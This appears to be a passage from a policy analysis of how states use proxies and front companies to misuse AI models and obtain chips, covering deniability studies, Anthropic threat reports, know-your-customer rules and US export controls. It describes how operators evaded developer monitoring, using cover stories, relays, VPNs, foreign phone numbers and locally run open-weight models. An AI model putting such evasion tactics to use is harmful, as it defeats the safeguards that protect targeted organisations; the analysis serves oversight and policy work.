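Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish deniability from uncertainty, since a state can deny an attack that everyone knows it made. They gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a story about an attack on American forces in Somalia. The attacker was the Iranian army, an Iranian-sponsored insurgent group or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and used either weapons or a cyberattack. Cadets were more likely to escalate after the more deniable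 attacks, but they chose less intense responses.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured escalation. They counted a response as escalation if, for example, it answered a cyberattack with weapons or struck a proxy's sponsor instead of the proxy. By that measure, there is much more room to escalate after a cyberattack by a proxy than after an armed attack by the Iranian army. This problem doesn't affect the finding that deniable attacks draw milder responses.

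Of the 245 cadets who read the story with no sponsor named, 141 still guessed that a state was involved. Of those, 44 chose Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. Hiding the sponsor spread suspicion over several countries, some of them presumably innocent.

The victim and other countries may also see the same denial differently. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, argue that people in the target country are angrier than people elsewhere, and that anger makes them more certain whom to blame. Their experiment, which described a terrorist attack, gave some support to this argument. If they are right, China's denials are more effective in countries i-Soon never hacked than in those it hacked.

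All these studies used violent or destructive attacks, and governments rarely consider military retaliation for stolen email, so the results apply only loosely to spying. They still suggest that concealment alone is a weak reason to hire a firm, since using a proxy reduces blame only modestly. The firm may even draw attention to its client. Cormac and Aldrich note that the American security company Blackwater hired so many senior CIA officers that some people regarded it as part of the agency.

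### Whom the story has to convince

Some scholars think a denial protects a state from other states, and others think it protects leaders from their own legislature and voters by letting them blame subordinates. Cormac and Aldrich argue that a covert operation usually has several audiences, which know different amounts about it.

In the AI cases, the operators also hid from the developer. GTG-1002's operators, the supposed American arms manufacturer and the virus-research platform all hid from Anthropic, which can ban an account on suspicion, without proving anything in court as a government might have to. But Anthropic has to judge a very large number of users, often from their requests alone, so a weak cover story can last long enough for the operators to finish something useful.

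A ban also tells the public little about a state's role. GTG-1002 lost its accounts, and China could still call the accusation unsupported.

### Whether AI makes exposure less likely

A firm that uses AI needs fewer people, so fewer people can leak. A hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, adds a witness because the developer can usually read the requests. Suppose that each of *n* staff has a chance *q* of leaking within a year, that the developer has a chance *d* of catching the operation, and that these events are independent. The chance of exposure is then:

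1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* × (1 − *d*)

With an invented *q* of 2% and no hosted model, a company with 70 staff, as i-Soon had, faces a 76% chance of exposure in a year. A team of ten, the size Jacob Klein thought GTG-1002 would have needed without Claude, faces 18%, and a lone consultant faces 2%. If the consultant uses a hosted model whose developer has a 30% chance (*d*) of noticing, the risk rises to 31%. On these numbers, one person with a hosted model is more exposed than ten people without one whenever *d* is above about 17%. Running a model on the consultant's own machine instead brings the risk back to 2%.

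Nobody outside the AI companies knows the value of *d*, and leaks are not independent. For example, poor pay gave much of i-Soon's staff the same grievance at once. The client's own employees can also leak. An outsider may have stolen i-Soon's files, in which case the number of staff would have mattered less than how much they wrote down.

Operations run with AI still leave many files, like those on the open server that Hunt.io found in Hong Kong. An operator who runs a model locally leaves no logs with the developer but still has to protect files like these. Other companies can also see parts of the operation. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) points out that hosting providers, technology companies and financial services firms control much of the infrastructure that proxies use.

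Stolen credentials can also make logs point to the wrong person, with or without a relay. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI model and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Even accurate logs rarely identify the client. Of the private parties in the table, only the Malian consultant's account pointed to a named agency without help from outside researchers.

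Hosted models make discovery faster. i-Soon operated for about 14 years before its files leaked, while Anthropic published its findings on GTG-1002 about two months after noticing the group. AI therefore probably makes denial harder for a state that insists on the best American models and easier for one that will settle for an open-weight model. The operators Hunt.io reported on and the Malian intelligence service had already moved some of their work to models Anthropic cannot monitor.

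### How far to trust company threat reports

Eight of the eleven cases in the table rest mainly on Anthropic's account. Its September report covers seven kinds of misuse, from hacking to weapons development, and Anthropic says the cases it describes "aren't typical misuse". Without overall figures, readers cannot tell how common these kinds of misuse are.

A case gets into such a report only if the operator used Claude, Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic thought the case worth publishing and safe to publish. This leaves out agencies that run DeepSeek on their own computers, operators careful enough to escape notice, and the US military, whose prompts Anthropic cannot see. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless users and foreign adversaries. The large number of Chinese cases may reflect heavy Chinese use, the extra scrutiny Anthropic gives to a country where it refuses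 to sell, or both.

Anthropic also has its own interests, since it competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude, and reports of this kind advertise its vigilance and the power of its models. Anthropic says that only one case, a copying campaign, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That could be because their safeguards work, because fewer people had access to the models, or because Anthropic missed some misuse.

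The reports also include admissions that don't help Anthropic, such as safeguard failures in Mali and against Chinese security bureaus, which a company has little reason to invent. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba, a competitor, need outside checking more than these admissions do.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence. According to Martin, security experts largely welcomed the September report, which includes indicators of compromise, unlike OpenAI's similar reports. GTG-20006 has the best independent support. Microsoft described the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did, so two companies observed the same activity. Their conclusions about who was responsible may be less independent, since Anthropic's attribution refers to public reporting.

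The evidence for the other cases is less complete. All Eyes On Wagner supports Anthropic's account of Radio Lengo Songo, and the American agencies support its account of the copying campaigns, but these sources may not be fully independent of Anthropic. The S2T brochure and the Hunt.io server show similar tools and methods but don't establish who was behind the accounts Anthropic banned. The reported summons to all seven Chinese AI companies suggests that China's regulator found the claims plausible enough to investigate.

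For Lakana 360 and the platform linked to BBS, the published evidence comes from Anthropic alone.

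## Know-your-customer rules

Most of the groups in these cases got an account before they came under suspicion. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. American banks must do some of this checking before they open an account. Since 2021 the US government has been trying to extend the rules to cloud computing and chips.

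### How a bank checks a customer

A full check has five steps:

1. The bank establishes the customer's identity. It collects a name, an address and an identification number, and verifies them against documents or databases.
2. It identifies the beneficial owners of a corporate customer, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it.
3. It asks what the customer does and what the account is for, so that it knows what activity to expect.
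4. It watches the account and compares the activity with that expectation.
5. If it suspects a crime, it files a confidential report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It must not tell the customer.

FinCEN formalised the second step in 2016 to make banks' screening more consistent, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

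A front company can pass some of these checks and fail others. If five partners each own 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% threshold, and the bank may learn only the manager's name. Monitoring matters most when a customer's documents are in order, because a company that claims to import furniture but never pays a furniture maker will look odd after a few months.

### Which steps carry over

Chip sellers can use the first three steps much as banks do. Large sales are fairly rare and end in a physical delivery, so the seller has time to examine the buyer. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owner, because a buyer in one country may have its headquarters in China. Stated ownership can be misleading, though. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to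 ostensibly American-owned companies that Chinese entities control. Sellers can do little monitoring, however, because they usually cannot observe the chips after delivery.

A cloud provider can keep monitoring its machines because they stay in its buildings. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even if the software were perfectly accurate, it would show only that somebody was training a model, not for whom.

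AI developers can often read what a customer asks for, whereas a bank sees only payments. But developers are badly placed to identify customers, because they sign up huge numbers of people online, many for small sums, and set their own rules on proof of identity. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four large vendors, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, tie requests to authenticated accounts, which falls short of a full regulatory check. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. American banks must keep most comparable records for five years. An investigator who learns of a front company a year later can therefore still trace its payments, but may find that its prompts have been deleted.

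Of the bank rules, the reporting requirement carries over least to AI companies. A bank must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, while Anthropic largely decides for itself which cases to pass to the authorities or publish.

### The rules so far

The US Commerce Department concluded in 2009 that its export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent access to one in another country.

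Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. The checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time so that the scheme covered only frontier model development. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. They also wanted the government to build its own expertise and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. They presented the scheme as more precise and flexible than existing controls, but not as a remedy for every risk from AI.

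The Commerce Department published its own proposal three months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or had "substantial control" over it, and to verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Providers could choose their methods as long as they reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Their foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. The proposal left open whether they should report other warning signs.

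The proposal had gaps that a front company could have exploited. It did not require providers to verify customers who appeared to be American, so a company with a cooperative American owner could have avoided the most important part of the check. It did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. It applied to raw computing on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have covered a Claude subscription.

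In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one that had provided the basis for the AI training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. In June 2026 *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still listed cloud KYC as a proposal by others, and noted the objection that it was incompatible with privacy rules.

Meanwhile, Commerce attached customer checks to its controls on chips. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain advanced models for companies based outside approved countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026), it imposed many of the same KYC conditions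 through individual licences and deals with particular governments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, sets out the licence policy for selling certain Nvidia chips to China. Exporters must certify that the Chinese recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. They must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The weakness is that the Chinese buyer does much of the checking. If a Chinese intelligence agency wanted to use the chips, the buyer might be legally required to help it and keep quiet.

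Congress has considered the rental gap too. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to the technology vendor Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but a House vote alone does not make the bill law.

The Commerce Department then narrowed the gap itself with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether a customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. These checks are meant to identify when a data centre needs a licence because it supplies such companies with a large amount of computing.

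Three details determine how well this works as a customer check:

- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips.
- The test looks at where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't hide a parent in Beijing.
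- The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use. In export law this includes an awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

China's own 2022 regulations on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to verify users by phone number, identity number or similar means. These rules help the Chinese authorities find out who is using a chatbot, but they don't help an American developer find out who is behind a Chinese relay.

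### Four customers from the cases

None of the four clients below is known to have rented hundreds of chips, so the November rule would probably not have applied to them. The table is based on the assumption that each applied for an ordinary business or personal account with a cloud or AI company that ran the same full check that a bank would run.

| Client | Identity | Beneficial owner | Purpose | Monitoring |
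|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor like i-Soon | Passes | Passes, until sanctions name the owner | Caught, if the seller looks at its customers | Probably caught once it starts hacking |
| MiniMax's shell company | Passes | Caught, if the seller traces the parent | Passes, unless the seller bans resale | Probably caught by its many users |
| Mali consultant | Passes | Nothing to trace | Passes, unless the consultant is candid | Caught, but late |
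| Relay's hidden end user | Never examined | Never examined | Never examined | Caught only if the requests give the user away |

i-Soon would have done well on paper. The purpose step was its weak point, because it advertised its police customers. A less open contractor would simply claim to test its clients' defences, as GTG-1002's operators did. To make the third step worth anything, a seller would have to ask for evidence, such as a contract with the organisation whose network the customer says it is testing.

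The definition of an owner matters in cases like the shell company that Anthropic links to MiniMax. The bank rule and the 2024 cloud proposal both define owners as individuals. If a parent company has many small shareholders, its subsidiary may truthfully say that nobody owns 25% of it, and name a local manager as the person in control. Under the November rule, a truthful answer would name the ultimate parent company, MiniMax. Neither test works well if the shell's owner on paper is a friend or an employee. The seller would then need evidence of control, such as who pays the bills.

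The consultant in Bamako was a real person with no company to trace, and would have passed identity checks. Monitoring caught the consultant, but too late to stop Lakana 360. A seller could have asked at the start whether the consultant had government clients, and a truthful answer would have made closer monitoring possible. Because a state intelligence agency can be a legal customer, the seller also has to decide in advance which governments and uses it will refuse.

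The seller's customer is the relay, so nobody checks the hidden user behind it. The Commerce Department's 2024 answer was to make resellers check their own customers. This can work for an authorised reseller, which could lose its contract, but an illicit relay hides the fact that it is reselling. Stricter identity checks would make the relay's accounts scarcer and more expensive but would not identify the user.

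### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 business accounts, of which 200 are fronts. Its know-your-customer check flags 80% of the fronts and 2% of the honest accounts. It therefore flags 160 fronts and 19,996 honest accounts, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are fronts.

The check is not a bad one. Fronts are just very rare, at one account in 5,000. If *p* is the share of accounts that are fronts, *s* the share of fronts the check catches and *f* the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is:

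*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A second check on the flagged accounts helps. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, 144 fronts and about 2,000 honest customers remain, and about 7% of the flags are right. A third check that performed equally well would leave about 130 fronts and 200 honest customers, so about 39% of the flags would be right. But the company would have missed about 70 of the 200 fronts across the three checks. Each check also has to use new evidence, because someone who reviews the same documents again will mostly repeat the first mistakes.

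Reviewing the first 20,156 flags at half an hour each would take about 10,000 hours, a manageable year's work for about six people. If the company instead automatically closed every account that both checks flagged, it would turn away about 14 honest businesses for each front. A flag is therefore a good reason to question a customer or limit what it can do, but not to ban it.

The company could also check only the accounts that use large amounts of computing. If there are 50,000 of these and they include 150 of the fronts, the first check would flag 120 fronts and 997 honest customers, so 11% of its flags would be right. After the second check, 52% would be right. The company would never examine the other 50 fronts, which would have included the Malian consultant. Egan and Heim's threshold involves the same trade-off, which suits the training of large models because that needs a great deal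 of computing.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common fronts are, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on that number. Relays often use accounts in bulk. If 5,000 of the million accounts were fronts, roughly the number in one group that Anthropic connected with Alibaba, about 17% of the first check's flags would be correct.

### Privacy, cost and displacement

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that cloud KYC conflicts with privacy rules. The Commerce Department disagreed in 2024, saying it had tried to make its proposal consistent with national and international obligations because the law either did not protect the information or allowed an exemption. It also decided not to require national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome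 and unnecessary for verification.

A customer database, even a lawful one, would be valuable to the people it is meant to stop. Chinese police paid i-Soon for a list of internet addresses that had visited a dissident newspaper. A file linking AI users' names to their accounts would make it easier to identify people, and i-Soon's business was breaking into systems that hold such data.

Governments can also use existing checks for other purposes. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to confirm that banks may ask about beneficial owners' immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warned that future officials might investigate whether banks had passed on such information for immigration enforcement. An AI company that collected identity information from its customers could face similar demands.

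Monitoring what customers do might replace some of this collection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests automated monitoring that would keep logs only when a very precise test detected signs of a specific misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens. Most customers' activity would then not be logged, but the calculation above shows how hard such precision is to achieve when misuse is rare. According to the paper, such misuse also may not always need enough computing to stand out.

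Most of the cloud companies and others who commented on the Commerce Department's early plans expected substantial costs. The department tried to reduce them by letting providers design their own checks and allowing American resellers to adopt a larger provider's programme. The banks' experience suggests that cloud sellers could also save money by not repeating ownership checks on existing customers. FinCEN has relieved banks of collecting the same ownership details every time an existing customer opens another account, and now wants to make that relief permanent. WilmerHale thinks the repeated collection had "little value" and annoyed customers. The money would probably do more good if spent on monitoring, provided that the seller checks again when a company changes hands.

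Some skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and some commenters argued that the rules would therefore not work at all. But a check that forces hackers to buy identities or recruit a local owner adds expense and involves another person who might expose them.

Commenters raised a harder objection, warning that foreign customers might leave for foreign providers if the United States restricted their accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its computing among several providers or countries, each of which may see nothing unusual. Egan and Heim hoped to limit this through international agreement, but the Commerce Department is relying more on pressure. Its Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the bureau's November rule with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

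An agency that uses a relay to avoid a know-your-customer check could pay for Claude and receive a weaker model. *KBF* (2026), a study of how to identify which model is answering, tested 28 relay and reseller services and found that seven gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they were supposed to provide. These mismatches were concentrated among services selling the more expensive Claude models.

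An agency that downloads an open-weight model avoids know-your-customer (KYC) checks because there is no seller to carry them out. How much capability KYC rules can deny a state therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the models that companies sell.

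## Export controls

Know-your-customer checks identify the customer, and export controls determine whether the sale may go ahead. Export controls require far less proof than the law of state responsibility does. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys AI chips, in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" that the company would divert them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not have to show that Megaspeed had diverted any chips, or that a government had told it to. A state's denial therefore does little to protect a firm that buys for it, and the firm is safer if nobody connects it with that state.

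### Goods, names and uses

An American exporter has to check the goods and their destination, the names of the other parties, and the buyer's intended use. A front company can get past each check in a different way.

| Control | What the exporter checks | How a front company gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | What the product is and which country it is going to | It takes delivery in a country that needs no licence |
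| Listed parties | Whether a buyer is on a government list | It has a name that is not on the list |
| End use | What the buyer will do with the product, and for whom | It gives a false account that the seller has no reason to doubt |

When chips leak through a third country, the government can require licences for exports to that country too. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed this requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Honest buyers there now need licences as well, but the bureau exempted companies with an American ultimate parent, provided that the exporter reports the sales. This exemption gives front companies a reason to find an American owner, as some Chinese-controlled chip buyers reportedly have already.

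Exporters can lawfully ship some advanced chips to China. The January 2026 licence policy in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each eligible chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may receive controlled goods only under licence. The department first published it in 1997 to flag parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) explains that the list now also covers activities against American national security or foreign policy interests. Officials usually refuse the licences, though listing is not a complete ban. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide on each addition, which takes much more effort than setting up a new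 company under another name.

End uses are the hardest to check because the seller deals only with whoever places the order and mostly relies on what that buyer says. An AI developer may see more, since a buyer who uses its hosted model for the paperwork shows it some of that paperwork. Anthropic, for example, says it disrupted a Russian procurement operation, GTG-27006, between December 2025 and August 2026. Evidence from developers could help export officials if it is passed on.

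### Companies that a listed company owns

Until September 2025, export restrictions on a listed company generally did not cover its subsidiaries unless officials had listed them too. The Treasury's sanctions are stricter, as the law firm Fenwick points out, because they cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a similar approach in its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. The bureau suspended the rule on 10 November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

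That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, citing the latest round of trade talks. As of early December 2026, the ownership rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless the bureau delays it again.

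Suppose company A is on the Entity List and owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of C. Neither B nor C is listed. The rule works one link at a time. A owns at least half of B, so A's restrictions apply to B, and B owns at least half of C, so they apply to C as well. If the rule multiplied the stakes, C would not be covered, because A's economic share of it is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the rule covers companies owned by these unlisted but restricted affiliates, and Thomson Reuters calls this a "cascade effect". After five links of 60% each, A would have less than 8% of the last company's profits, but the rule would still cover it.

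If a listed company, A, owns 49% of B, and B owns 49% of C, both B and C are free to buy because A owns less than half of B. C would still be free to buy if B owned all of it, because B has no restrictions to pass on. If another listed company owned 1% of B, however, B would be restricted, since the rule adds up the holdings of listed parties.

A nominee holds shares in their own name on someone else's behalf. Suppose A, a restricted party, owns 49% of B, B owns 49% of C, and a nominee holds another 11% of each company for A. A's real stake in B is then 60%, and restricted parties own 60% of C, 49% through B and 11% through the nominee. The rule should cover both companies, but a seller who checks the share registers will see A with only 49% of B and B with only 49% of C.

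A could also control B without a secret agreement if an independent shareholder with 11% usually votes with A. The Affiliates Rule would not cover B in that case because it counts ownership, and A owns only 49%. The rule would also not cover iFlytek Digital, whose ultimate beneficiaries after its reported sale were iFlytek executives, unless those executives were listed themselves or held the shares for iFlytek.

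The suspension of the ownership rule matters less for advanced chips, because since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The rule matters more for other items, such as ordinary software and spare parts, because an Entity List entry can cover all items under American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a year's suspension would reduce licence applications by only about 245, Thomson Reuters reported. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, since many exporters would drop a sale rather than apply for a licence they expected officials to refuse.

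### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed International began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Liang cites a Bloomberg calculation that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and described it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Cotton (2025) described near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia and executives who mostly worked in China, in a letter to the Commerce Department based on New York Times reporting. US officials had also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

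According to ownership records, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner in November 2023, the same month exporters began to need licences to sell chips to buyers with Chinese parent companies. The timing may be a coincidence, but a careful exporter would have asked about it. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both companies. The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm there.

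The American investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Department of Justice (2026) does not usually comment on open investigations, but it and the Commerce Department did so on 17 November, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate information.

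On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and four affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Because the ownership rule was suspended, it had to name each company. It also named Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian affiliates. That arrangement does not show who used the chips. The department did not add Alibaba itself, which is on the Pentagon's separate 1260H list.

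Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations" (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). The Malaysian ministry has since denied clearing the company, saying that its visits were routine and that it was checking for illegal re-exports (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). On 12 November Megaspeed said it had cooperated with the Commerce Department and had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). It did not answer The Straits Times' questions about the listing.

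Nvidia also says that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped selling to Megaspeed the same year, though it may have done so as a precaution. Nvidia is not a neutral source, because it sold the chips and has opened an investigation into its chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. It says it has no reason to believe that the relationship compromised national security or company secrets.

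The main allegation of a link to the Chinese state also concerns Alice Huang, who US intelligence agencies believed was passing information to Beijing, according to The New York Times. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears, and Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over ties to China. Even if the agencies are right, passing information to Beijing is different from buying chips on its orders. Singapore's own investigation concerns corporate fraud and misleading suppliers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

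### Rented computing after 19 November

Chips like Megaspeed's could serve Chinese customers without leaving Malaysia. Speedmatrix puts its servers in rented data centres there, and a Chinese company can use such a server over the internet. The bureau meant its November rule on remote computing to narrow this gap. In the rule, it also makes claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so past rentals could still lead to disputes.

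The rule is an end-use control with a threshold of about 750 Nvidia H200 chips. The bureau considers licence applications case by case, so it can still approve some rentals.

The rule closes several gaps that a simple ban on sales would leave. It applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. It counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are usually exempt from US controls, but the rule makes no such exception. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases.

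The threshold is high for anyone who only wants to run a model. A server with eight H200s, about 1% of the threshold, can run DeepSeek's large R1 model. A contractor of i-Soon's size or a provincial police bureau could rent several such servers without coming near the threshold. If an H200 costs $30,000, the threshold is about $22 million of chips, and Megaspeed's reported imports were worth roughly 200 times as much. The rule should therefore slow the training of new Chinese models much more than it limits a state's use of existing ones.

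The threshold applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so it doesn't cover a customer's total use across unrelated providers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see. Alibaba runs online shops and trains Qwen, so the operator of a data centre serving it would need to know whether Alibaba was using the chips to recommend products or to train Qwen.

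A front company with hidden Chinese owners remains the hardest case, because an operator can make reasonable checks and still be fooled. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Its success will depend on those data centres' customer checks. The rule's details may change, because the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

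### Controls on models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the Anthropic episode and treats the result as a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what might trigger another withdrawal.

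A government can withdraw a hosted model by ordering one company to shut off access. Relays that resell the model lose it immediately, whereas Anthropic's account bans often interrupt relay operators for only a few days. Because honest customers lose access too, such an order is too broad to use against a single suspected front company, and governments are unlikely to repeat it often.

The American government had earlier planned a control specifically on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the unenforced rule, including its classification for weights, in November 2026. The control would not have stopped distillation either,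 because a company that trains on Claude's answers never receives Claude's weights.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's October article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

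Registration could make it harder for Beijing to claim ignorance of some exports. If a Chinese company installs a restricted model for a foreign security service, the government will have a record of the export. Approving an export is still very different from directing what the customer does with it.

China's draft exempts technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Beijing could therefore delay the release of a new open-weight model, but the draft would not restrict those that DeepSeek and Alibaba have already released.

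A government would struggle to control a model's weights after the developer publishes them. Export controls work by stopping a transfer, and they need a seller or host who can refuse, but anyone who holds a copy of the weights can pass it on. Withdrawing the original download would not affect the copies that PLA contractors have installed, or the local model that writes dossiers for Mali's intelligence service. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model from such users has to act before its developer publishes it.

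## AI companies' access policies

A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn a customer away at any time, even if it lacks proof that would satisfy a court and the customer is not on a government list. A government cannot recall an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude some countries and limit their strongest hacking models to customers they have vetted. Google develops its own models but also sells Claude through its cloud business, so some of Anthropic's rules apply to Google's customers.

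### Countries and owners

Claude and ChatGPT are both unavailable in China, but users can evade country blocks fairly easily. Staff at three Iranian state propaganda bodies registered for Claude with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Anthropic could identify them partly because they kept naming their employers in conversation.

A country rule also makes it easier to ban someone whose purpose is unclear. In May 2026 Anthropic banned researchers in unsupported regions who had used Claude in state-backed work on venoms and toxins. The work had largely medical aims but could also have produced harmful compounds, and Anthropic says it cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields. Because the researchers had evaded its regional limits, Anthropic could ban them without establishing their intent.

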